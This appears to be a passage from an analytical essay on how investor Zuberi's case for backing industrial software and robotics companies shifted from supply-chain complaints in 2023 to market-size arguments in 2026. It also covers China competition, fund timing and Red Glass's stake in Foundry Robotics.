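In 2026 Zuberi argues for investing in much the same kinds of companies, but his reason is now the size of the market. His April episode of *Deployed* is titled "The Global Software Market Is Just Too Small" (Porter, 2026). The Post Money notes list defense as one of seven industries, alongside construction and manufacturing.

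In 2023 Zuberi blamed big suppliers for standing between startups and carmakers. Bosch was evidently one of them, though the transcript has "the bosses of the world", probably a mishearing of "the Bosches of the world". The later Post Money notes open with Bosch as proof of how much software physical industries already buy.

China appears in neither episode description, but this is only weak evidence about what he said, because Deployed ran for 51 minutes and has no published transcript. The cyberweapon in the Post Money notes was probably Stuxnet, which damaged Iranian centrifuges and which most experts attribute to the United States and Israel.

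His argument doesn't seem to depend on rivalry with China, since a factory owner who wants cheaper inspections will buy the software whatever happens in the Taiwan Strait. Other investors in the same field do cite China. The venture firm a16z warns that a company in Suzhou sells gears for robot joints for 30 to 50 percent less than comparable Japanese ones, and argues that America must not lose in robotics.

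Timing is a bigger difficulty for his thesis. According to an analysis in Fortune (2026), the largest gains will come only as companies rebuild their plants around AI, which can take 25 years in heavy industry. A venture fund usually lasts about ten years. But companies replace control systems and software every 5 to 15 years, so vendors like Nozomi can sell to existing plants much sooner.

Red Glass has also backed Foundry Robotics, which raised $19 million for robotic assembly and wants to rebuild American industrial capacity, according to Remix Reality's *Foundry Robotics Raises $19 Million to Build AI-First Robotics for Manufacturing* (2026). Of the fund's known investments, this one is most closely related to his 2023 complaint about supply chains. If Foundry's robots make assembly cheap enough, customers will have a reason to use the company even while they can still get everything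 they need from China.
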